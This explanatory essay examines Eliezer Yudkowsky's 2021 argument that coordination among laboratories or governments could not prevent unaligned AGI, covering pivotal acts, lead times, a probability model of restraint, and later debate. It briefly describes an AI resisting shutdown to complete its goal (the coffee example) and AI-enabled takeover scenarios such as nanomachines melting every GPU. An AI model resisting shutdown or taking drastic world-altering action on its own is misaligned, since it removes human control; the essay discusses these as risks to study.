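# Yudkowsky's 2021 argument that governance and coordination could not prevent unaligned AGI

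## The September 2021 discussion and the terms it uses

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, took questions from an invited group in a private online chat. Much of the discussion concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and perform the range of tasks humans can, at or above their level. Yudkowsky expected the first AGIs to be lethal if their owners ran them at full strength. He said he knew of no plausible agreement among laboratories or governments that would stop somebody from building one. He thought cooperation might delay the outcome by months or a few years, but preventing it would require an AGI that did what its builders intended and was strong enough to stop every other project.

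Since 2023, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded has campaigned for an international halt, meaning a binding, enforced agreement among states to stop progress toward machines far more capable than people until somebody can build them safely. Yet in the 2021 chat, he had said that Earth was never going to do that kind of thing.

### Yudkowsky's institute in 2021

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By MIRI's account, he looked into the question and decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute shifted its focus to what it then called the Friendly AI problem and now calls alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with threats to human survival, and moved in 2013 to mathematical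 work on what an intelligent agent is.

In 2017 MIRI started a new and mostly secret research programme. Nearly all modern AI is trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step to improve its outputs but produces a system whose workings its makers cannot interpret. MIRI's researchers hoped to find a different way to build AI that would let them understand how it worked. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director Nate Soares reported that the project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. It had moved too slowly for the time they thought remained before AGI. Some of the staff left, others stayed to try to rescue the work, and the leadership said it was regrouping.

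MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. It skipped its winter fundraiser because donors had already given enough, so money was not the trouble. Other research also continued, including Scott Garrabrant's work on how to model an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's work on reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis considered.

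Soares could not tell whether the failure came from MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory, and he kept some hope for the theory. One institute's failure is weak evidence that nobody can solve alignment, but MIRI's leaders did not base their pessimism on it. They already thought poorly of most proposals from other groups. So Yudkowsky entered 2021 without his preferred approach and with little faith in anyone else's. When a participant asked early in the chat how he would reassign researchers if he were dictator, Yudkowsky answered that his first thought was "I don't know."

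### How the chat worked

The chat ran on chathamroom.com, which Ben Weinstein-Raun had built. The name seems to refer to the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. The room was stricter. Yudkowsky told the invitees that neither he nor MIRI would know who had sent a given message. He posted under his own name, and everyone else appeared as "Anonymous". He asked them to share only thoughts they actually held, not guesses about what someone else might object to. He also warned them that MIRI might publish parts of the conversation.

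MIRI (2021) posted the "partially redacted and lightly edited" transcript on its blog on 11 November, under the title "Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions". The participants had said little about when AGI would arrive, so the post opens with a passage in which Soares puts the probability of AGI by 2070 at around 85%.

One participant, Steve Omohundro, chose to sign his name. He is a computer scientist known for an early argument that goal-seeking machines would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. After reading the discussion, he wrote that he agreed with most of Yudkowsky's specific points but was much more optimistic. He proposed that nobody should run an AI system without a mathematical proof that its behaviour stays within safe limits. Yudkowsky doubted that any theorem about the numbers inside a network could establish what the system was trying to do in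 the world. Their long exchange is almost entirely technical, and Omohundro said the social side would probably need other strategies. Anonymous participants raised all the objections about cooperation, governments and public opinion.

Because every unsigned speaker has the same label, readers cannot count the objectors or follow one person's view through the conversation. For example, two consecutive messages defend the idea of slowing research through public fear, and they may come from one person or two. Silence doesn't mean agreement either, since MIRI did not say how many people were present and cut some of what they wrote. The transcript does show that someone present thought each objection worth making, under an instruction to be sincere and with no reputation at stake.

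Most of the participants were probably in or near AI safety research. One asked about "researchers here (or within our influence)", and another described the staffing of Redwood Research, an alignment organisation then only a couple of months old. None mentioned having negotiated a treaty or worked in a ministry, which is worth remembering when reading their exchanges about governments.

The evidence for Yudkowsky's own views is much better, though he was typing answers to whatever came up. He ended one account of why alignment is hard by calling it a very fast gloss. In the same month he held a longer series of conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which MIRI published in full. In a comment added to that log (Ngo and Yudkowsky), he asked readers not to report any one point as his "main" idea, because he argues differently depending on where the other person gets stuck. The same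 caution applies to the chat. His few exchanges on coordination come near the beginning, in reply to a participant who asked whether his gloom was mainly about technical or social problems. MIRI's summary of the chat does not mention them. It covers the field's lack of progress, Yudkowsky's lack of promising research ideas, and some steps he thought useful anyway, such as building the capacity for large, unpublished alignment experiments.

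### What the terms mean

Nobody in the chat defined AGI, and the participants used the word for a wide range of machines. AGI differs from superintelligence, which is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky said he had come to find it more plausible that the world could spend some time with AGI before superintelligence arrived. He also allowed that a machine might be superhuman at designing proteins but worse than a person at manipulating people, because its makers had asked it not to think much about psychology.

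Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its builders intend. An unaligned system need not hate anyone. Yudkowsky alluded to a stock example in the field, a machine sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist that, whether or not its makers wanted it to. He put "unaligned" in quotation marks when he described companies eager to build such a system. They would see a marvellous or profitable product and would not expect it to destroy the world.

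Coordination, in this debate, means laboratories or states agreeing to hold back, share a lead or restrict others, and keeping to the agreement. It can range from two companies promising each other not to race to all of humanity declining to build AGI, and much of the disagreement in the chat depends on which scale the speaker has in mind. Governance means control of AI development by law, treaty, regulation or state enforcement. It is one way to hold parties to an agreement, though laboratories can also coordinate without any state. The word "governance" does not appear in the transcript, where Yudkowsky talks about governments, intelligence agencies and "natsec" (national security) people.

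Yudkowsky's argument also depends on lead time, the interval between when the first group can build AGI and when the next group can. He put it at between three months and two years. Proliferation, the spread of the ability to build AGI, ends the lead. It can happen through publication, theft or independent discovery, or because compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems) gets cheaper.

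In the 2021 debate, a pivotal act is an action that ends the danger of anyone building unaligned AGI, usually with the help of an aligned AGI. The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's circle and has a wider official definition. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, defines it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". "Pivotal" originally covered disasters too, so a machine wiping out humanity also counted as a pivotal event. Researchers kept needing a word for good outcomes alone, and by late 2021 they had narrowed the term to those.

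The bar for calling something pivotal is set high to stop researchers from defending any project they like on the ground that it helps a little through a long chain of effects. Arbital excludes curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, because the contest over AGI would carry on as before. The entry compares AI research to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, some good and some fatal. A card that changes the share of good aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a good ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

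That definition does not require an AI. The first example on the list is enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are markedly smarter than anyone alive. The closest thing on the page to a political solution is a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, and it is listed only as a borderline case.

The term "pivotal act" was fairly new to most of the people who argued over it. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong recalls hearing it discussed only from 2020, and much more after MIRI released its 2021 conversations. In the first of those, on 5 September, Yudkowsky told Ngo that whoever built AGI first would have to use it to "flip the gameboard" before too many others had it too. As an example, he described a swarm of self-replicating microscopic machines that would melt every GPU, the type of chip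 on which developers train AI systems. He added that he did not plan to do this and had in mind a different act that would be easier to align, but he did not name it. He used the GPU example to convey how powerful such an act would have to be, and how far outside acceptable politics.

In the chat, Yudkowsky dismissed a proposal to keep AI safe by restricting it to tasks whose outputs people can check, arguing that nothing a machine could do under that restriction would be "powerful enough to save the world". In his view, an aligned AGI that could build mature nanosystems, machines engineered at the scale of molecules, would supply enough force to stop the next group from building an unaligned AGI. Readers who know his conversations with Ngo will recognise this as a pivotal act. It is fair to use that term here, but the chat is not its source, since the word "pivotal" never occurs in the published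 transcript.

### The preface on cooperation

Before publication, Yudkowsky added a preface, which he credited Andrew Critch with prompting. Critch, an AI researcher who later wrote against plans for pivotal acts, had reminded him that gloom about coordination can be self-fulfilling, since people who believe cooperation is impossible will not try it. Yudkowsky responded that at least some of the leading people in AI, "say at Deepmind and Anthropic", seemed to him the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was gloomy about what happens once the technology has spread beyond them.

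He then advised anyone who would rather cooperate to consider joining forces with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, or with whoever else was in the lead and also preferred not to destroy the world, and not to be too picky about it. Even if other parties jumped in and the world ended a year later, he said, that was better than it ending at once. He finished with "Maybe the horse will sing," a line from an old story about a condemned man who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, reasoning that a lot can happen in a year.

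Yudkowsky retracts none of the argument in the preface, since he still expects the technology to reach people who will not cooperate. But the preface does rule out reading him as saying that laboratories should not bother trying to cooperate. It is also slightly at odds with the chat, where he responded to a suggestion to stir up public fear by asking what a delay of three months or two years would be for, "if we all die at the end". The difference may be partly that he thought a public scare would use up a great deal of goodwill and might make it impossible to run the project that could save the world, whereas an understanding between laboratories that already wanted one would do them far less harm.

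## Why he called the problem technical when others called it one of coordination

Early in the chat, after Yudkowsky had called the situation "incredibly grim", a participant asked him whether the problem was mainly technical or mainly social. The participant said both kinds of problem might have solutions, but one might be harder to solve than the other.

Yudkowsky said the problem was "technical difficulties", and that everybody would still die even in a vastly better social situation. He argued that a handful of cooperating projects could not stop another group from building a lethal AGI "3 months or 2 years later", and neither could a handful of major governments that were unwilling to start nuclear wars over the matter.

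An anonymous participant said the problem sounded like a large-scale coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't really been considering a humanity with "a collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that shut down all progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only in one hidden base, but he did not think Earth would ever have done so. He concluded that "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem."

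### What each of them held fixed

Neither speaker disputed the other's account of how the world ends, in which nobody can align an AGI in time and somebody builds one anyway. Changing either condition would prevent the disaster. Which one a person calls "the problem" depends on which one they take as a given. Fire investigators similarly blame a warehouse fire on faulty wiring rather than the oxygen in the air, though the fire needed both, because somebody could have repaired the wiring. Yudkowsky treated the inability of nearly eight billion people to agree as a given, like the oxygen, while the participant treated it as something that might have gone otherwise.

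So the disagreement was partly about words and partly about the factual question of how much coordination people could achieve. In his answers, Yudkowsky mentioned coordination among a few projects or governments at one end and a hivemind at the other. Many possibilities fall between these, such as a treaty among most of the countries that can make or buy advanced chips, with penalties for those that stay outside. Nobody in the chat asked him about such a case, and he gave no argument that it was not even remotely plausible.

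Yudkowsky also did not hold the technical side to the same standard. Later in the chat he said that the field was waiting for "a miracle" before anyone could align an AGI, and that even a first builder who kept the technology from spreading and had two years to work would need one. By "miracle" he meant a fact that contradicted his picture of the world in a favourable way. If a solution should be set aside because it is unlikely, that applies to alignment as well as to a worldwide agreement. To treat them differently, he has to argue that a small group could exploit a technical surprise by itself, whereas a social surprise would have to reach everybody and last. He had argued something similar years before, but he did not repeat it in the chat.

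Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro also disagreed about whether the obstacles to using proofs for AI safety were technical or social. When Yudkowsky doubted that proofs about a network's numbers could make it safe, Omohundro answered, "Those sound more like social concerns than technical ones, though." He thought researchers had settled on a sloppy method because it let them put something together quickly, and that a more careful research culture would choose methods that allow proofs. Yudkowsky thought this would require a "major total shift" in how people do machine learning. Because he did not expect one, he treated the prevailing method as a fact about the technology rather than a habit that people could change.

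### Two objections from the participants

After the hivemind remark, a participant asked why a handful of coordinated projects couldn't prevent the catastrophe by building an AGI aligned to its users' interests. The participant reasoned that either such a system was too hard to build or it would fail to stop the other groups, and doubted that it would fail. The participant argued that nobody except "omnicidal maniacs" wants an unaligned AGI, and that people who set out to build one want the benefits of automated intelligence and do not foresee the consequences. On this view, a project that supplied those benefits could remove their reason to build, and an aligned AGI could help to stop whoever was left.

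Yudkowsky accepted that an aligned AGI could in principle stop the others, but he denied that anybody could produce one in time. A system able to stop the next group would have to be powerful and operate in a dangerous domain, and he thought aligning such a system was too hard to finish in the three months or two years available. His example was an AGI that builds nanosystems. Even if the projects agreed to build it together, they might still be unable to align it before the world ended.

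Yudkowsky's answer was that for an ordinary, moderately cooperative world to survive, alignment would have to take less time. This explains his choice of the word "technical" better than the hivemind remark does. If alignment took only a month, one careful project, or a few that trusted each other, could complete it while everyone else kept competing, and humanity's failure to agree would not matter.

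Yudkowsky's reply had not dealt with the claim that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, so a participant raised it again. The participant summarised his position as a threat model in which the nearest competitor is at most N years behind, with N less than two, and aligning an AGI takes longer than N years even for a group that can already build an unaligned one. At some point in this model, a competitor who doesn't care about safety builds the unaligned AGI. The participant asked why, if nobody wants that outcome, the shared preference doesn't prevent it, and whether it would take more than N years to get everyone to realise that they hold this preference and are acting against it.

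Yudkowsky replied that many people working on AI at the time would be "really gung-ho" to build such a system because they saw its attractions but not its danger. He then listed the groups he expected to get the technology after the leader, each less reassuring than the one before.

The reply is consistent with the participant's observation. Yudkowsky claimed that the builders' preference for living would not restrain them because they saw no connection between it and the system they were building. That belief could change, and a builder who became convinced of the danger would have the same reason as anyone else to stop. For this reason, Yudkowsky limited his forecast to "anything like the current world", and he expected neither vast improvements in that world nor a long wait before AGI.

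Yudkowsky never answered the suggestion that a safe project could win over the others by giving them what they wanted. Omohundro began his own list of intuitions with a related claim, that nobody powerful wants to create unsafe AI, though they do want AI's capabilities. He added that none of the valuable, well-specified uses of AI require unsafe behaviour. If he was right, a company could make money and a ministry could get protein designs without anybody running a dangerous system. A safe project might still not win over people who think a dangerous system will earn more, or who don't believe it is dangerous.

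### The premises

Yudkowsky never set his argument out formally. Put together from his answers, it has five premises.

1. Some group becomes able to build an AGI before anyone knows how to align one.
2. An unaligned AGI, run at full strength, kills everyone.
3. A second group gains the same ability after a lead time L of between three months and two years, and further groups follow.
4. No plausible agreement makes every one of these groups hold back.
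5. An aligned AGI strong enough to stop the others would end the danger, but making one takes a time A, and A is longer than L.

Somebody therefore runs an unaligned AGI before there is an aligned one to prevent it. Disaster comes if A exceeds L and some later builder does not hold back.

In that condition, people who call the problem technical emphasize that A exceeds L, while those who call it one of coordination emphasize the builder who does not hold back. The condition leaves out another way to fail, which is that the first group may not hold back for as long as the alignment work takes. Yudkowsky worried that builders who expected an arms race might push too fast and make the first AGI the fatal one. A short lead can therefore do damage before it runs out, by leading the first group to rush.

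He thought L depended on how early a laboratory stopped publishing. A laboratory that keeps publishing until it is obvious that its system will scale to AGI has already published nearly everything a rival needs, and he estimated that the rival would then need about three more months. He therefore wanted laboratories to let their researchers keep results secret well before that point.

He was vaguer about A. He said that even if a miracle made alignment possible, the work would take some minimum amount of time. He came closest to giving a figure when he replied to a participant who wanted to design nanosystems "the hard way", with AI speeding up only tasks that people already know how to check. Yudkowsky thought that China would end the world with code stolen from DeepMind "50 years of natural R&D time" before that method produced anything comparable. This was an offhand guess about one approach,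 with no calculation behind it, but it suggests how large he thought the gap was. Raising L from three months to two years would matter a great deal if A were three years, but very little if A were 50.

Yudkowsky's premise that no plausible agreement would hold everyone back was the one the participants disputed most directly and the one he supported least in the chat. He described a series of increasingly careless builders and predicted that even if the first three factions refrained from running their systems at lethal levels, "the 4th party will go for it". This is a plausible account of what happens if nobody intervenes, but he said much less about what a determined attempt to intervene could achieve.

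### Why moderate restraint fails when there are many builders

A little arithmetic shows why the number of builders worried him. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody in the chat proposed them. Let n be the number of groups that become able to build an AGI before an aligned one is ready, and suppose that each holds back with probability p, independently of the rest. Then

probability that all hold back = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

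If p is 0.9, most people would call each group responsible, but the probability that they all hold back is only 0.66 with four groups, 0.35 with ten and 0.12 with twenty.

| Groups able to build AGI | All hold back if p = 0.9 | All hold back if p = 0.99 | p needed for a 90% chance that all hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.974 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.995 |

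In this model, the probability of 0.9 has to cover the whole waiting period. If it covers only one year, the probability that four groups all wait for two years is 0.43. If one group is certain to go ahead, the probability of success is zero however careful the others are. The last case is closest to what Yudkowsky said, since he talked about a fourth party that would go for it and never about probabilities.

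Independence means that knowing what one group does doesn't help you predict what another will do. But builders read the same papers and watch each other, so their choices are not independent, and the chance that all of them hold back may be higher or lower than independence implies. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some shared experience, such as a frightening accident, convinces everyone of the danger, after which each of twenty groups holds back with probability 0.99. Otherwise, each holds back with probability 0.54. Each group's overall probability of restraint is still 0.9, but the chance that all twenty hold back is about 0.65, compared with 0.12 under independence. An enforced agreement could have a similar effect, because it gives all the builders the same reason to stop at the same time.

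Restraint by some groups could also make restraint by others less likely, because the last group still building would have the whole prize. In the extreme case, ten groups that each hold back with probability 0.9 can fail every time, because exactly one of them, though not always the same one, goes ahead.

There are three ways to improve the odds. People can make each builder more likely to hold back, by persuasion or by force. They can keep the number of builders small, through secrecy, security or control of the necessary hardware. Or they can shorten A, so that fewer groups become able to build AGI before an aligned system is ready. For example, if two groups a year gain that ability, cutting alignment work from five years to two reduces the number of groups from ten to four. At p = 0.9, this raises the chance of success from 0.35 to 0.66.

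The model helps explain why Yudkowsky said of his own suggestions for slowing the next competitor that "None of that saves us without technical alignment progress." With two new builders a year and p at 0.9, the chance that everyone has held back so far halves roughly every 3.3 years. If restraint is incomplete and the number of builders keeps growing, restraint eventually fails, so the delay helps only if technical alignment work progresses in the meantime.

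But the arithmetic does not show that the technical route is better. With ten groups, halving the time needed for alignment would mean that only five had to hold back, which would raise the chance of success from 0.35 to 0.59. Raising each group's chance of holding back from 0.9 to 0.99 would instead raise it to 0.90. The better choice depends on which change is easier to make, and a formula cannot determine that. Yudkowsky based his conclusion on a view of the world he had formed long before.

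### The same argument in 2006 and 2008

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky classified strategies for reducing risk by how many people must go along with them. He drafted the chapter in 2006, and it appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

A unanimous strategy needs everybody, so a single defector or small group can wreck it. A majority strategy needs most members of some large group, such as voters or countries, to act in a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to do a particular task. Economists who study public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them, make a similar distinction. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish*, a blog essay on global threats, cites asteroid deflection as a good that one country can provide for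 all. Limiting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of many countries' efforts. Preventing catastrophe from biological weapons research depends on every country, since one programme could cause it.

Yudkowsky thought local strategies were ordinarily the most plausible. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but still vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. He did not think majority strategies were hopeless, and granted that some had succeeded. But he said they take decades, and that anyone unwilling to devote a whole life to one shouldn't bother. He also warned that historians write about the movements that had an impact and pass over the many that didn't.

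Yudkowsky argued that the right kind of strategy for AI depends on how powerful the machines turn out to be. If no single AI can do catastrophic damage, and a majority of "Friendly" (aligned) AIs can protect people from an unfriendly minority, a majority strategy is enough. Legislators could require researchers to report how they make their systems friendly, or penalise those whose systems cause harm, and the law would not have to catch every mistake. If one AI can do catastrophic damage, a majority is not enough. Yudkowsky insisted that people can no more choose which case holds than they can choose the speed of light.

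He thought the most likely case was a first-mover effect, in which the first AI past some threshold determines what happens to everyone afterwards. He compared it to humans, who were only slightly ahead of chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology. In this case the task is local but extremely hard. Somebody has to make a friendly AI once, at the first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. This is the same argument he made in 2021, with its race between A and L, except that in 2006 he expected the decisive event to be a sudden jump in one machine's intelligence.

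In another case he described, a single AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly ones, and no AI is strong enough to stop people from building more. Only a strategy that everyone followed would work then, and "in this scenario we are doomed", because people who keep building AIs will eventually build a destructive one, just as anyone who keeps dealing from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs. He applied the same reasoning to AIs that limit their own abilities, which make no difference to the outcome if they can't stop somebody else from building one without the limit.

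The chapter also applies the classification to technology. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one is a difficult majority strategy, and halting one altogether "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy". When a participant suggested in 2021 that humanity might coordinate not to build AGI, Yudkowsky had already classed that option as impossible fifteen years earlier.

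However, the classification counts how many people must behave well and overlooks enforcement. A halt does require everyone capable of building AGI to refrain, but a majority can force a minority to refrain, so far fewer people may need to agree than to comply. Laws against murder work this way, imperfectly. To do the same for AI, a majority of states would have to be able to find and stop a secret builder, and Yudkowsky argued in the 2008 chapter that they could not.

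His reason was that building a dangerous AI required no rare materials, only knowledge that humanity still lacked. People who try to limit nuclear proliferation concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, which are rare and take large installations to make. But "computers are everywhere", he wrote in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, even in wristwatches and dishwashers. He could imagine regulations that controlled a small set of very expensive supercomputers, but laptops eventually match the supercomputers of earlier years. He would not have argued for such rules, which he thought the whole AI community would fight. Nor would he have put much effort into opposing them, because he did not expect the people building a friendly AI to need the largest machines.

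The chapter adds a reason to expect the number of possible builders to grow. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine the minimum understanding a researcher needs to build an AI falling as hardware improves. Evolution is the limiting case, since it produced intelligence through enormous amounts of trial and error with no understanding. Better hardware therefore lets less capable groups succeed by brute force, but he saw no obvious way for it to help anyone make the result friendly. In the terms used above, better hardware adds builders without shortening A.

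He illustrated the danger with a story about successful international cooperation. A benign consortium of governments develops molecular nanotechnology, prevents accidents, and puts up global defences against malicious use. But tiny, immensely powerful computers become widely available anyway, and someone uses them to build an unfriendly AI by brute force, without understanding it. The governments' cooperation on nanotechnology does not save the world from the AI.

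By 2021, Yudkowsky's own remarks gave reason to revise part of this picture. He told the participants that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little clever design it took to produce systems that generalise, and by how quickly those systems improved with more computing power. If AGI requires very large amounts of computing power, missing knowledge is not the only obstacle, and the comparison with uranium holds up better than it seemed to in 2008. A laptop would still be enough eventually if nobody restrained progress in hardware and software, but until then someone might be able to find the large machines. Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion in the chat.

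### The exception in *AGI Ruin*

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. He called it "a poorly organized list of individual rants" and said the alternative had been to publish nothing. In one item he addressed the question the participant had raised nine months earlier, and argued that the world can't just decide not to build AGI.

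Yudkowsky wrote that GPUs are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading group gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it. Weaker and weaker groups will then gain it, using a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power. He argued that if all the powerful groups refrain from building AGI, they postpone the deadline for solving alignment but do not remove it.

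He then made an exception, saying the deadline would disappear if progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. His reasoning requires both to stop, because better algorithms alone would eventually let groups with modest machines build AGI, and cheaper chips alone would eventually let groups with modest budgets do so.

The illustrative model above has six builders after two years, the leader and five followers. At p = 0.9, the probability that they all hold back is 0.53. The item is mainly about the period after that, when the number of builders keeps rising and the newcomers are people who were never part of any agreement among the leaders.

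The item in *AGI Ruin* is a better argument than the one in the chat. The hivemind remark only made universal restraint sound absurd. *AGI Ruin* says what refraining would have to include in order to work, so a reader can ask how much of it is achievable. This does not show that he had become more hopeful. He still thought that the leaders of some large groups openly disdained talk of AGI safety, and he named Facebook's AI laboratory as an example. But the exception describes a possible policy, and a politician or diplomat could at least start from it.

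One might still question the demand for a complete halt, since the argument requires only that nobody reaches AGI before alignment is ready. Slowing hardware and software progress tenfold would turn two years into twenty. That would probably be enough if alignment took fifteen years, but useless if it took a century at any level of effort. Yudkowsky insisted on a full stop because he believed that alignment would take a very long time or that nobody knew how to begin, so a demand that looks purely political also depends on his technical premise.

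### How readers responded

Judging from their titles, most of the posts that link to the LessWrong copy of *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* are about alignment research. Within five days of publication, one post covered what to do if alignment were futile, and another made a positive case for aligning AI systems of the current kind. A commenter suggested offering the world's best mathematicians, such as Terence Tao, $5 million to work on the problem for a year. These were sensible things to discuss if Yudkowsky was right that the problem was technical.

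A few readers discussed how A, L and the number of builders were related. One objected that Yudkowsky treated having an AGI as binary. This reader argued that partly aligned systems might make later unaligned ones slightly less likely, so that systems would be better aligned on average, and that this improvement could lead to more. In that case A would not be a single deadline for one project, and partial success would make later builders more likely to hold back. The reader did not think this was the most likely outcome, and objected only that Yudkowsky's model excluded it.

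Another commenter doubted that rivals would do nothing while one country's AI rapidly increased its own intelligence. Even governments with no interest in alignment would fear becoming powerless. The world already reacts with alarm when Iran or North Korea works on a small number of nuclear weapons, and threats over AI could be military or even nuclear. Restraint of this kind would require neither an agreement nor acceptance of Yudkowsky's view of the danger. But the commenter added that it could fail if the increase were gradual, because no moment might seem right for a confrontation, or if the United States were responsible, because others might not want to fight the strongest country in the world.

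A third person replied that people are bad at uniting against the real threat. During the Spanish conquest of Mexico, some inhabitants called for all the native peoples to unite and expel the invaders, but they were a minority, and many others fought on the Spanish side. The first commenter pointed out that the comparison is limited because the two sides had developed in isolation and one was far ahead in technology when they met, whereas modern competitors find it harder to get that far ahead or to keep a big project secret.

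One reviewer on the LessWrong page of *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* thought it was the first post to discuss concretely what different actors could feasibly achieve without seeming political or delusional. Years later, a commenter tracing the early history of calls for a pause gave some credit to the anonymous participant in the chat who had called the problem one of coordination. But the commenter noted that the participant had only been asking questions, and that open advocacy of slowing AI down dated from 2022.

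*The problem of graceful deference*, a later essay about deferring to Yudkowsky, suggests that the field invested too much in technical research and too little in "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build AGI. It offers this as an impression, without figures for how researchers or donors divided their effort. It blames the fact that many people deferred to him at once, and recommends that they say openly when they hold an opinion mainly because he holds it. Yudkowsky's own advice in the chat did little to encourage technical work. When a participant asked whether to concentrate on alignment or on slowing the next competitor, he sketched a few ways of slowing competitors, doubted that they would work, and asked what other people were supposed to do about alignment "when I'm not sure what to try there myself".

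## Whether the AI laboratories could hold back together

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky predicted that if AGI came in anything like the world of that time, DeepMind would get it first. He expected another group to have it about a year later, unless China, France or some other country immediately stole the code and ran it with more computing power. If that group was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded earlier in 2021, he could imagine it also declining to turn its system up. But after two years AGI would start to reach Facebook AI Research, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing copies from one another. He did not see how the world could survive beyond that point.

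Yudkowsky later described how theft could lead to disaster. In his scenario, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal the code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies, as he had heard its intelligence service sometimes does, and everybody dies. The French service is only trying to help domestic firms, and nobody in the scenario wants a weapon or a war, but a single theft still leaves three more companies with the code.

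An agreement between DeepMind and Anthropic would have covered the groups that worried Yudkowsky least among those that might get AGI. He did suggest persuading groups that had AGI to coordinate and avoid an arms race, though he was unsure anyone could do this in real life. To help for long, such an agreement would also have to keep the technology from every group that might otherwise get it later, and he thought AI researchers had strong reasons to spread it.

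### The incentive to publish

A researcher who discovers something can keep it quiet, announce and demonstrate it, publish a paper explaining how to reproduce it, release the code, or release the trained model. Each further step reveals more to rivals and earns the researcher more prestige. Yudkowsky described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up in exchange for status and higher salaries.

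People overuse common resources because each person bears little of the harm they cause. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand papers each bring AGI one day closer. Each author gains a publication and shortens the time before AGI by only a day, but together the papers shorten it by nearly three years.

Yudkowsky thought it was futile to wish that everybody would act against their own incentives. He wanted companies to change the incentives a little, by letting researchers keep a discovery secret and still get promotions, high salaries and technical support for it. He stressed that this had to be a normal career path, because hardly anyone would do it if they had to use up a lot of goodwill to get permission and then never got promoted.

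Yudkowsky also wanted companies to limit what their researchers told one another. At DeepMind, for example, accomplished researchers could form small groups and tell nobody outside their group what they found, except perhaps Demis Hassabis. He argued that ordinary company secrecy would not be enough, because if 150 people know an idea, some of them will chat about it over a beer with outsiders present. System administrators can also access the code and the models, and people of doubtful loyalty would copy them once things had visibly started to go wrong.

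That last point strengthens his case against closing late. A laboratory that waited until the last months would already have published most of what a rival needs, and it would be trying to tighten security just when its own staff and foreign spies had the most reason to breach it.

At least one participant thought a closed project sounded feasible, and suggested DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI or a new organisation to host it. The project would need trustworthy people who understood machine learning, and the participant didn't think it impossible to find five among the group's acquaintances. It would also need compute, which more money could buy. The participant doubted that DeepMind and OpenAI were publishing everything, and asked whether theft was the bigger obstacle.

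Someone also proposed Redwood Research. Yudkowsky had not ruled it out, but as far as he knew, Redwood had not shown it could develop anything like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He was warier of OpenAI because he thought openness was close to the worst possible strategy. He said he would reconsider if OpenAI renamed itself "ClosedAI" and fired everyone who believed in its original mission.

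The participant turned out to be right that large AI companies could keep research closed. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell access to their best models without releasing the models themselves, and they keep some models entirely internal. Anthropic has begun to require that its most sensitive models train and run only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). None of this required researchers to sacrifice their careers, because a company that sells its models has a commercial reason to keep its methods from competitors. Yudkowsky's proposal, by contrast, was meant to let a few people he trusted run alignment experiments without helping anyone build AGI sooner.

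### How far behind the followers are

The followers are close behind despite this secrecy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the leading models. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted on LessWrong by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

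If model lags are a fair guide, the lead is near the short end of Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years.

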